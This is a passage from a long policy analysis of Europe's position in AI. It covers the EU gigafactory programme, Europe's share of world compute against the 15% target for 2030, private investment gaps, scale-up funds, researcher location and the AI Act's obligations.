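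In March 2026 the KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, asked the EU not to let a consortium build a gigafactory if a large non-European cloud company has a dominant or controlling position in it. This would help raise the share of compute that Europeans own, but it might also reduce the amount built in Europe, because the excluded companies have the most money and experience.

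### What each side is spending

World capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If spending roughly follows ownership, the five American companies account for about $700 billion of it in 2026. This is only an inference, but it fits the trend. Traders Union's *Europe at 5 percent of global AI compute while U.S. dominates* reports that the commentator James Pethokoukis put American technology firms' spending at more than $400 billion in 2025.

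The five companies may not be able to keep raising their spending at this rate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find new investors. If investors became unwilling to fund them, Europe's relative position would improve even without new construction in Europe.

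A comparable total for China is difficult to establish, so its hardware is a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chinese developers nevertheless make much better models than Mistral does. By the estimates above, China has one to three times as much compute as Europe, yet its best model scores 20 points higher than Mistral Large 4. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and much of the compute in Europe isn't available to Mistral. Still, it suggests that a shortage of chips is only part of Europe's problem.

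The EU and its member states are offering up to €10 billion for the gigafactories, which officials expect to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The EU would pay up to €500 million each for four projects and up to €1 billion each for three larger ones, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. That comes to a maximum of €5 billion, and the member states would presumably pay the other €5 billion.

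The letter's "tens of billions of euros" includes private money that investors have not yet committed, and the EU's own contribution is at most a quarter of what the phrase implies. The correct figure would have strengthened the signatories' argument by showing a wider gap with the United States.

### The gigafactory programme

The EU already has 19 AI factories, which are publicly supported computing centres for start-ups, researchers and industry. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factory (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

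The Commission announced the plan in February 2025. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, with possible sites from Finland to Greece, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. In April 2025 the Commission planned to open the formal competition in the last quarter of that year, according to Capacity's *Inside Brussels' blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU*. The Commission later moved the opening to the first quarter of 2026. EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites.

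The competition works as follows:

1. Companies, investors and public bodies form a consortium. They can propose a site in one country or linked sites in several, according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.
2. National governments commit their share of the money. Eighteen had signed a joint purchasing agreement by the time of the launch.
3. EuroHPC JU evaluates the bids. Consortia have to show that they will have enough electricity and will use energy and water efficiently. It planned to choose the winners by early 2027.
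4. The winners sign contracts and start building in 2027. They have to begin operating within 18 months of signing, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*.
5. EuroHPC JU and the participating countries buy computing time from the gigafactories, as it explained in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

The gigafactories will probably use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on EU affairs. Officials hope that steady demand from the gigafactories will eventually support European chip designers.

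National governments caused the latest delay. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In a notice it updated on 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for Lot 1, one of the competition's two parts, to 4 February 2027 to give member states "the necessary time to complete their national budgetary procedures" and submit their financial commitments. It kept the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December.

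Politico reported the delay on 8 November, and the Chinese news site Guancha relayed the article in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (2026). Guancha calls it the second postponement, which fits the dates if the deadline moved first to 3 December for both lots and then to February for Lot 1. Jan Kavalírek, a former Czech AI envoy who had worked on his country's bid, told Politico that some documents had evidently not arrived on time. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, said that governments that miss their deadlines should stop blaming the EU for missed opportunities.

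A delay of under three months for part of the programme would matter little by itself, but the competition had already opened more than half a year late. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the longer the EU takes to spend a fixed budget, the smaller the share of the world's compute it buys.

A rough calculation shows how little €30 billion would change Europe's share:

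- The 200,000 chips in Colossus cost $7 billion in early 2025, or $35,000 each. At about $1.15 to the euro, €30 billion would buy a million of them, if none of the money went on buildings or power.
- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware costs doubled every year. This means that a dollar buys about 26% more compute each year, so in 2028 the same money might buy two million H100-equivalents.
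- If the world's stock was 17.1 million at the end of 2025 and doubles every year, it will be about 137 million at the end of 2028. The gigafactories would then hold 1.5% of it. If the stock grows 2.5-fold every year, they would hold less than 1%.

Epoch AI estimates that the American chip company Broadcom shipped the same amount, two million H100-equivalents, in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The gigafactories can't raise Europe's share from 5% to 15%, though they could still matter a good deal to the European researchers who get time on them.

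### Whether the gigafactories would have customers

The think tank interface criticizes the Commission for treating a lack of compute as the main reason Europe hasn't done better in AI. It argues that demand will decide whether the billions achieve anything. It says a gigafactory could serve either one or a few anchor customers with enormous needs, as American and Chinese operators do, or many clients with small and medium-sized workloads.

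Europe is short of anchor customers. If seven gigafactories shared two million H100-equivalents, each would average nearly 300,000. The 3,800 chips Mistral used for Large 4 would have filled a few percent of one site for about two months. An operator that can't fill its site loses money quickly, because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

Supporters of the programme can reply that Mistral's training runs are small partly because it hasn't had access to more chips. Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, quoted by Guancha, argues more broadly that if Europe doesn't build the infrastructure, companies and developers will move to places that have it. There is also plenty of demand outside the frontier laboratories, which probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The operators will have some customers from the start, because EuroHPC JU and national governments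 will buy computing time.

Public purchases protect the operator more than the taxpayer, because a government can pay for computing hours that nobody uses. Euronews (2025) reported that the Tony Blair Institute wanted to stimulate private demand by giving companies credits to spend on computing time. The requirement for private money is probably the best safeguard. Investors asked for €20 billion will want to see signed customers first, and if they refuse to invest, the EU will have spent little before learning that interface was right.

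### Electricity, grid connections and permits

Data centres already account for 3% of the EU's electricity demand, according to a Reuters figure cited by Guancha. High energy costs probably hold back AI in Europe less than analysts often suggest. Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025, which comes to about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours over a year at full power. If a similar European site paid five cents more per kilowatt-hour than an American one, a figure chosen only for illustration, its electricity would cost an extra $130 million a year. That is about 9% of the cost of the chips, which comes to $1.4 billion a year when written off over five years. A company could well choose to build in Texas rather than Germany for that reason, but the difference can't explain why America has about 14 times as much compute as Europe.

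If those chips stood idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, their owner would lose $1.4 billion of their value, which is more than the higher electricity price would cost over ten years. Companies avoid this loss by not ordering chips until they have a connection date, and if the date is too far off, they build somewhere else.

Europe 2031 forecasts that large data centres will take several years to build even under optimistic assumptions. If Europe had decided in 2026 to expand much faster, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031. Europe 2031 suggests building in regions with steady supplies of fossil-free power and on former industrial sites in countries such as Germany and Poland, where some sites already have gigawatt-scale grid connections. Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries today, but France, with its nuclear plants, is forecast to hold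 37% by 2031.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes special compute zones with faster permits, which it thinks would attract private investment without much public spending. This is probably the cheapest way to get more compute built in Europe, although a quick permit helps little where the grid has no spare capacity. The zones would do less to increase European ownership, since American cloud companies are best placed to use them.

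### The target of 15% by 2030

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan for using AI in European industry. It includes a target for Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026). Aghion, Vestager and their co-authors had proposed the same target in September. Snabe's plan isn't binding, and the public can comment on it until 22 January 2027, according to The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026).

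Going from 5% to 15% means tripling Europe's share while the world total also grows. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year for four years, Europe's has to grow by a factor of 3 × *g*⁴ over those four years. The table starts from the end of 2026.

| World growth per year | World stock after four years | Growth Europe needs in total | Growth Europe needs per year |
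|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (illustration) | 16× | 48× | 2.6× |
| 2.5× (Epoch AI's current rate) | 39× | 117× | 3.3× |

The 2.5 figure is for growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not in the total stock. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and Epoch AI separately found that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The sales growth rate was roughly 6 in 2023 and could fall further. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they aren't statistically significant.

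Multiples of 48 and 117 make the target look harder than it is, because Europe would need to grow 16-fold or 39-fold just to stay at 5%. The share of new chips Europe would have to obtain is a more useful measure. If the world's stock grows from 100 units to 1,600, Europe's has to grow from 5 to 240, so Europe needs 235 of the 1,500 new units, or about 16%. At Epoch AI's rate, it needs about 15%. Europe could still reach the target after a late start, because most of the chips that will exist in 2030 haven't been made yet. Even if it kept getting only 5% of new chips until the end of 2028, it could reach the target by taking 17 or 18% of them in the following two years.

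Paying for the target is the harder part. At today's level of world spending, 15% of new compute would cost up to $150 billion a year, and world spending is rising. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) gives a figure of €500 billion for Snabe's plan. Spread over four years, that is about $144 billion a year, which would roughly pay for the target if all of it went on compute and world spending stopped growing, but neither is likely.

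A 15% share of the world's AI compute would also require a lot of electricity. Europe 2031 forecasts about 373 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, so 15% would be 56 gigawatts, compared with the 21 gigawatts Europe will have on current plans. Running 56 gigawatts all year would take about 490 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of the electricity the EU uses today.

Europe would also have to get the chips, and manufacturers are already producing close to as many as they can. Europe 2031 therefore assumes that Europe's gain would come out of other regions' shares, with the United States losing about 9 percentage points and China 1.5. Aghion, Vestager and their co-authors want willing member states to use Europe's strengths in the supply chain, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. Using ASML as leverage could secure more chips,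 but it could also provoke retaliation from the United States, which supplies most of the AI chips Europe buys.

How realistic the target is depends on whose compute counts. If data centres that American companies build in Europe count, 15% by 2030 is very ambitious but conceivable, given enough power and quick permits. If only European-owned compute counts, Europeans would need about half of all the compute that the five big American companies didn't own at the end of 2025, which looks out of reach by 2030.

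## Investment, company growth and the movement of researchers

A 15% share of the world's compute would cost far more each year than investors currently put into European AI companies. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, private investors put $20.9 billion into AI companies in Europe and $285.9 billion into those in the United States, about 14 times as much. The gap has widened. The signatories think promising European companies leave largely because money is short, but it is hard to tell whether the lack of money causes Europe's weakness in AI or follows from it.

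### What the 14 to 1 ratio covers

The figures come from Quid's investment database and cover venture capital and other private funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude takeovers, stock market listings and spending by large companies such as Google on their own data centres.

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $110bn | $19.5bn | $9.4bn |
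| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $20.9bn | $12.4bn |
| Part of the 2025 total for generative AI | $163.6bn | $3.2bn | $1.5bn |
| 2025 total as a share of GDP | 0.9% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 639 | 161 |

The 2024 figures are calculated from Stanford HAI's growth rates. The shares of GDP are approximate and based on assumed totals of about $30 trillion, $26 trillion and $19 trillion.

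The European total of $20.9 billion almost certainly includes Britain's $5.9 billion. Stanford HAI lists the 15 countries that attracted the most money, and the four EU members among them (France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden) received $10.4 billion between them. Sweden came last with just under $1 billion, so if the total left out Britain, at least eleven more countries would each have needed nearly as much as Sweden to make up the rest. Taking Britain out leaves about $15 billion for the EU and raises the ratio to 19 to 1.

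America's larger economy explains little of this, since the ratio is still about 12 to 1 relative to GDP. The ratio has also grown quickly, from below 6 to 1 in 2024. Between 2013 and 2024 American companies attracted about nine times as much investment as British, German and French companies combined, and in 2025 about 20 times as much. The evidence for the letter's claim of a widening gap is therefore stronger for capital than for models or compute. But a few large deals can inflate a single year's ratio. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year. If a few companies of that size stopped raising money, the ratio could fall as fast as it rose.

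The funding gap is widest in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), where the ratio is 51 to 1. For all other AI companies it is about 7 to 1, and the ratio of newly funded companies is 3 to 1. Europe starts a respectable number of AI companies but falls behind mainly in the very large sums that frontier developers raise.

China's private total is lower than Europe's even though Chinese models are much better, but that total leaves out other sources of funding. Chinese authorities also invest through government guidance funds, which are meant both to earn a return and to serve the state's priorities. By one estimate that Stanford HAI cites, these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $132 billion of private money that Chinese AI companies attracted between 2013 and 2025. In March 2025 China announced a further state venture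 fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. The private figures also exclude what established companies such as Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, spend out of their own profits.

European governments have not filled the gap with public spending. Stanford HAI puts their AI contracts at about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain. The American government spent about $20.4 billion over the same period, although that figure includes grants as well as contracts.

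### Why a growing company moves to America

A hypothetical software company in Porto has a working product and 60 employees. Getting this far is not especially hard in Europe, where founders start more companies each year than in the United States, according to Belga News Agency's *EU proposes scale-up fund to retain promising tech startups*. The company now needs €200 million to expand.

Most European funds are too small to invest €200 million in one company on their own. A venture capital fund seldom puts more than about a tenth of its money into one company, because many of its investments will fail, so it would need about €2 billion to provide the full amount. The European commissioner for start-ups, Ekaterina Zaharieva, says that scale-ups struggle to raise more than €50 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission plans to create fund to help scale-ups compete with China, US*.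 According to the same article, the money available for such rounds in America is "at least" seven times the European amount. Belga reports "up to" seven times, so the number is best treated as a rough guide.

Europe's venture funds are small partly because of its pension systems. American pension funds supply a good deal of venture capital, but France, Germany and Italy pay most pensions out of current workers' contributions, so they have much less pension money to invest. European insurers mostly hold bonds, which suit the fixed payments they promise customers.

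So the Porto company turns to an American fund. Most of the money for large funding rounds in Europe comes from investors outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times. The fund may ask the founders to set up a parent company in Delaware, because its lawyers know Delaware's company law and don't want to learn Portugal's or that of the 26 other EU countries. Nobody has to relocate at this stage.

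Young companies can't match the salaries at Google, so to attract staff they offer stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at today's price. Suppose an engineer has options on 10,000 shares at €1 each and uses them when the shares are worth €21, for a gain of €200,000 on paper. If her country taxes the gain at that moment, at 45%, she owes €90,000 on shares that she probably can't sell yet. If it waits until she sells, she has the cash to pay the tax. A company with staff in five European countries may have to design five option schemes, and some of its employees will prefer a plain salary from a larger employer.

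Customers may matter more than any of this. A sales team in the United States can approach hundreds of very large companies in one language, while a comparable set of customers in Europe is spread over many languages and national purchasing habits. Once founders have American investors and spend half their time with American customers, moving the headquarters to the United States is a fairly small step.

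Belga reports that nearly 30% of European unicorns, which are private companies worth more than $1 billion, moved abroad over 15 years, often to the United States. These moves probably affect the investment figures too. If Quid assigns companies to the country where they are headquartered, investment in a company that moves to the United States is counted as American instead of European.

### The 28th regime, capital markets and stock options

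The 54 want a company to be able to "incorporate once and operate under one set of rules in every member state". The EU's planned version of this 28th regime is called EU Inc. A founder in Porto could choose it instead of Portuguese company law, and an investor in Helsinki or New York could use the same contracts for every EU Inc. company. This would remove some of Delaware's advantage at very little public cost.

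National ministers adopted their negotiating position on 23 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). They must agree a text with the European Parliament before it can become law. Five days later, Euronews asked in the headline of *EU Inc* (2026) whether the plan was dying over workers' rights. Unions and members of the Parliament were demanding guarantees for employees in return for unblocking it, according to Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026). One obvious worry is that companies would choose the European form to escape national rules, such as Germany's requirement that employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 staff. The more national protections legislators write back into EU Inc, the less it will resemble a single set of rules, so the final text could pass and still disappoint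 the signatories.

A single market for capital would let savings move more easily across borders and into riskier investments. At a forum in May 2026, Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said that Europeans hold around €12 trillion in household savings and invest too little of it in start-ups and advanced technology (Jegelevicius, *Brussels Economic Forum 2026*, 2026). Moving 1% of those savings into AI companies would provide €120 billion, more than six years of private AI investment at Europe's 2025 rate.

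The savings exist, but governments can't simply redirect them. Savers keep money in banks because they may need it, and pension funds must put pensioners' interests before those of start-ups. A government can remove limits on how much a pension fund may put into venture capital, or offer to share the losses. Forcing the fund to invest would leave pensioners with the losses if European start-ups turned out to be poor investments. Legislation is also advancing piecemeal. In November the European Parliament voted on rules to protect retail investors and on the information document they receive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). These rules may encourage some households to invest, but they do not direct pension savings into scale-ups.

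The most useful change to stock option rules would be for every country to tax the gain when an employee sells the shares. This would cost little but be difficult to pass, because EU tax measures need the agreement of all 27 governments. A group of willing countries could align their rules without waiting for the rest, and employees there would benefit at once.

### Public funds for large investments

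The EU has been building a series of public funds that make progressively larger investments in companies. The European Innovation Council, which backs high-risk innovation, makes the smallest, of up to €30 million per company. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU rejected an earlier Commission proposal to add €2.7 billion to the innovation council's budget, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission has now proposed tripling that budget from 2028, the newspaper reports in *EU plans deep tech fund, digital identity in bid to scale innovation*.

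For the next stage of funding, the Scaleup Europe Fund will invest up to €300 million per company. It has €5 billion and will typically invest more than €100 million at a time, according to the Scottish Rural Network's *€5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund set to boost European tech growth*. At that size, it can fund at most 50 companies. EQT, a Swedish investment firm, manages the fund on commercial terms and chooses the companies independently. Backers include Novo Holdings of Denmark and the Wallenberg family's investment arm, according to Emerging Europe's *Europe's billion-euro bet on keeping its champions at home*. The first investments were scheduled for autumn 2026, according to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* page.

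On 25 November, a week after the press reported the letter, the Commission proposed the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund alongside a law on quantum technology (*Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*). The fund would invest in AI as well as quantum technology, although the headline of Euronews' *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026) refers only to quantum. Citing the FT, Stanciuc (2026) says in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* that the fund is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology.

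A Commission official said "larger tickets" were missing, meaning investments above the Scaleup Europe Fund's €300 million limit, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The EU, member states and partners such as the European Investment Bank would put public money into the proposed €50 billion fund to attract private investors, and the fund would take direct stakes in companies. Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, called €50 billion a "starting point", but the amount is only an aim for now because it depends on the next long-term budget. The fund therefore probably can't make large investments before 2028.

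The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund's €50 billion, spread over seven years, is about €7 billion a year. If all of it went to AI, which it won't, it would raise private AI investment in Europe by roughly 40% from its 2025 level. That annual amount is about 3% of what investors put into American AI companies in 2025, and OpenAI's March 2025 funding round alone would have used up most of the fund. The fund could help Europe keep a few dozen large companies, but it is too small to finance a European company on the scale of OpenAI.

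Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that the EU meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and misses them when it relies on private money. If Gupta is right, the fund's promised private contributions are its weakest part, and the letter's request that governments become large early customers deserves more attention than it has received. A government contract gives a young company revenue, and private investors value revenue more than the presence of a public shareholder.

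### Research output and influence

Europe is far stronger in AI research than in AI investment. At the forum Jegelevicius covered, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that researchers based in the EU write 22% of the world's AI papers, compared with 17% for the United States.

Stanford HAI also puts Europe ahead of the United States, though with lower figures. Europe produced 11.1% of AI papers in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, with China first at 17.8%. The shares are low because 39% of the papers in its database have no known country. Leaving those out gives Europe 18% and the United States 12%. European papers drew 19.5% of all citations to AI papers in 2024, compared with 12.6% for American papers, so the average European paper seems to be about as influential as the average American one.

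Europe does worse among the most influential papers. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, Chinese institutions to 41, British to nine, German to eight and Swiss to seven. These numbers add up to more than 100 because a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each. Germany was the only EU member among the ten places Stanford HAI lists. The American total has fallen from 64 in 2021, but China and others have gained far more from this than the EU has.

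Europe is also behind in AI patents. It received 3% of those granted in 2024, and its patents receive only about 4% of citations from later patents, compared with 52% for American patents. Inventors tend to cite patents from their own country, which raises the American share, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

None of these measures captures frontier models well. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, although their share of notable new models rose. The leading developers now keep much of their best work private. A region could therefore rank well for papers while falling behind in the techniques that matter most for frontier models.

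### Where the researchers work

Stanford HAI also counts AI authors and inventors by country, using data from Zeki, which identifies people by their papers, datasets and models. The United States had about 220,500 in 2025. The eight EU countries with published totals had about 120,500, including 48,500 in Germany. Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands had more per capita than the United States.

The EU has more than half as many AI researchers and inventors as the United States, but about one-nineteenth of the private investment. A general shortage of trained people is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on European AI companies. A shortage of the few hundred people who have built a frontier model is more plausible, but Zeki's counts are too broad to show it.

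These figures show where people work rather than where they trained, so they can't establish how many Europeans have left. AI talent migration to the United States has dropped by 89%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This should make it easier for Europe to keep its graduates, but the figure covers people of all nationalities and is weak evidence about Europe's most sought-after scientists.

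The letter says Europe's best minds in AI "too often" do "their best work for foreign companies", a complaint more about who employs them than where they live. John Thornhill, a *Financial Times* columnist, wrote that Jürgen Schmidhuber, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis were Europeans who pioneered modern AI, but that American and Chinese companies developed and spread it. None of the three settled in Silicon Valley. Schmidhuber did his best-known work in Germany and Switzerland, Hinton moved to Toronto, and Hassabis stayed in London and sold DeepMind to Google. Yann LeCun trained in Paris, spent decades in America, and now chairs a company in Paris. Persuading researchers to stay in Europe would not address the letter's complaint if they then worked for American laboratories in Munich or Zurich.

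### The plan for flagship institutes

In response, the signatories propose jointly funded flagship institutes that would give researchers access to "world-class compute" and work closely with European companies to bring research into use.

The model is ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. European machine-learning researchers founded it in 2018 as a network of university groups, partly to stop talent from leaving. In its doctoral programme, students have supervisors in two countries. Its institutes, which came later, are separate centres that recruit internationally and offer researchers stable funding. Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the letter's signatories, directs research at the Tübingen institute.

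It is too early to call this model proven, as the letter does. The Tübingen institute started only in 2023, so no one can know yet whether its researchers will stay in Europe permanently. A useful test would be to follow its recruits for ten years and compare them with similar scientists who took ordinary university posts.

Among existing EU schemes, the European Research Council funds individual scientists, chosen on merit, with up to about €2.5 million over five years for an established researcher. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme pays for researchers to train and work in other countries. Both have good reputations, but neither gives anyone a permanent laboratory or a large stock of chips. At the Colossus price of $35,000 a chip, spending a whole €2.5 million grant on chips would leave nothing for salaries and buy about 80, compared with Mistral's 3,800.

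A flagship institute could probably help most by providing chips. It couldn't outbid companies for staff. In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the start-up Windsurf, in a deal that also brought it key employees, according to Stanford HAI. An institute can offer secure posts and freedom to publish, which appeal to many scientists, but only if they can run serious experiments. Four thousand chips at the Colossus price would cost about $140 million, plus power and replacements every few years. That is a small sum beside the cost of the gigafactories, and it may be the letter's best value for money. The institutes might not even have to buy the chips if the gigafactories gave them computing time.

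The political danger is that every government contributing money will want an institute, or at least a branch. If the EU spread the money over 27 sites, it would repeat the fragmentation that Piotr Sankowski criticises in Europe's national language models. The signatories don't say how many institutes they want, or who would choose the cities.

### Whether lack of money is the cause

The Commission's vice-president for industry, Stéphane Séjourné, told Belga that the problem is "both regulatory and financial". Many investors would add that European AI companies have too few customers and offer lower returns, which gives investors good reason not to fund them. If so, public funds would mostly buy stakes that other investors did not want.

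Some of the letter's signatories have argued that money isn't scarce. More than 100 founders and chief executives joined a campaign led by the venture capital firm Balderton, according to City AM's *Revolut, Wayve and Elevenlabs join European tech sovereignty push*. "The talent is here, the capital is here, the ecosystem is here," said Anton Osika of Lovable, who also signed the letter, which says that too many companies must look across the Atlantic for capital. The statements differ partly because Balderton wants to attract founders, while the letter's signatories are asking governments for money. Capital may also be available to some companies and not others. Lovable is one of the fastest-growing start-ups in Europe and has no trouble finding investors.

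Some European AI companies do raise large rounds. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch company ASML, and raised more in September 2026. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in early 2026, before it had a product to sell. City AM reported that ElevenLabs was in talks to raise money at a valuation of around $11 billion. These cases show that investors will back a European company heavily if they expect it to succeed, but they are rare. Mistral's 2025 round alone was worth almost half of the private AI investment that Stanford HAI records for France that year.

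Capital crosses borders easily, so a shortage of European funds should affect who owns a strong company and where it ends up more than whether it gets funded. An American investor who sees a promising start-up in Porto can buy a share of it. The shortage is therefore a serious problem for technological sovereignty and tax revenue, but a less convincing explanation for why Europe has so few frontier developers to begin with.

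The investment figures for 2025 also support the sceptics' view. Money for AI was plentiful that year, and American investors were free to spend it in Europe. Yet private AI investment grew by 160% in the United States and by only 7% in Europe. European savings habits and company laws barely changed from 2024 to 2025, so they can't explain the sudden change by themselves. Investors were mostly backing a handful of American companies whose sales were growing very fast.

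Sales differ about as much as investment does. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $25 billion and Mistral's at $400 million, a ratio of about 60 to 1, while the ratio of investment in generative AI is 51 to 1. Comparing two companies with two continents is crude, but investors appear to be investing roughly in proportion to what customers spend. European organisations use AI about as widely as North American ones, but they buy much of it from American companies. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 91% of European organisations reported using AI in at least one part of the business, about the same as in North America.

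The signatories can reasonably reply that revenue depends on earlier investment. OpenAI can charge more because its models are better, and its models are better partly because it spent billions on them before it had many customers. Ecosia dropped Mistral over quality and reliability, and Mistral could probably have improved both with more chips. A company that can't raise money early will have weak sales later, and investors will then cite those sales as a reason not to invest. Because of this loop, comparing totals can't settle the question.

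Founders who sell their companies can also fund new ones. Peter Sarlin, who sold the Finnish company Silo AI to the American chipmaker AMD for $665 million, has since invested in Lovable, CuspAI and AMI Labs, among others, according to Thornhill. Finland lost control of an AI company in the sale, but several European start-ups gained an investor who knows the business. America has many more people like Sarlin because it has had decades of such sales and listings. Thornhill blames European business leaders and fund managers, as well as politicians, for failing to build a European "funding machine".

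The evidence best fits a shortage of capital for companies that need between about €50 million and a few hundred million euros. Above that level, it points more to a shortage of customers and proven returns. The Scaleup Europe Fund will be a fairly good test of whether the capital shortage exists. EQT has to invest on commercial terms, so if it quickly finds good companies that others had failed to fund, the signatories will have been right about the missing capital. If it struggles to invest €5 billion, or mostly joins rounds that American investors would have filled anyway, a fund ten times as large would be hard to justify.

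## Whether EU regulation is the cause

EU regulation probably explains only a small part of Europe's gap with the United States and China in AI, though many company heads blame it, along with a lack of capital. Hardly anyone denies that the rules impose some costs. But for EU digital law to explain a material part of the gap, the costs or uncertainty it creates would have to be large compared with the gap and weigh more on European companies than on their foreign rivals. Data protection law may have done more harm than the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, which gets most of the blame.

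### Who blames the rules

On 10 November 2026, eight days before the FT reported The54's letter, Prime relayed another FT article about a warning on AI. According to Prime's text, the warning came from 16 European business associations in a letter to members of the European Parliament. Prime's headline, which translates as "Europe risks losing the AI race because of its own laws, the FT writes", makes it look like the newspaper's opinion.

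The associations complained about limits on using data to train AI. They argued that if the rules make data too hard to use, European companies won't be able to develop their own models, and Europe will have to keep relying on AI from elsewhere. They were trying to influence the data provisions of the Digital Omnibus, which the Parliament was still negotiating. One of the signatories, DigitalEurope, has Google and Microsoft among its members, and looser data rules would help them too.

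The heads of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens made a broader complaint in a joint article for several European newspapers in May 2026. They wrote that Europe was still debating regulation while others were putting AI into robots and other physical systems, according to The Stack, a technology news site. They asked for "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* adds that they wanted more state support for industry and merger rules that would let European companies combine. The magazine also mentions six to twelve months of compliance work for every new AI system, but gives no source. It misstates the AI Act's maximum fine as 6% of turnover, when the maximum is 7% for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches.

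Only Mistral among the seven companies competes to build leading general-purpose models. The others mainly put AI into machines, networks and business software. The seven companies' article is therefore better evidence that the rules hinder the use of AI in European products than that they hold back European frontier models.

In mid-2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, made a more specific request in an open letter called *Stop the Clock*. It asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral signed it, as did Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, who later signed The54's letter. The54's letter asks for further cuts, so the changes the EU has made since *Stop the Clock* have not satisfied the people who signed the later letter.

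### Which duties fall on whom

The AI Act treats the developer of a model differently from a company that uses the model in a product such as a recruitment tool. Developers of general-purpose models have to document how the model works, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts most developers of open-weight models from the documentation duties.

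The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Mistral Large 4 is probably close to that threshold. If its roughly 3,800 chips were as fast as H100s, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran for 60 days at 40% of top speed, the total would be:

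3,800 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁴

That is slightly below the threshold, and Mistral would probably have exceeded it with newer chips. A national language model with a thirty-fifth of those resources would reach only about one forty-fifth of the threshold. The strictest rules therefore apply mainly to American and Chinese developers, and to almost no European developer except Mistral.

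High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. A chatbot that drafts ordinary emails isn't high-risk. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system complies before selling it. An employer or bank that uses the system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the results.

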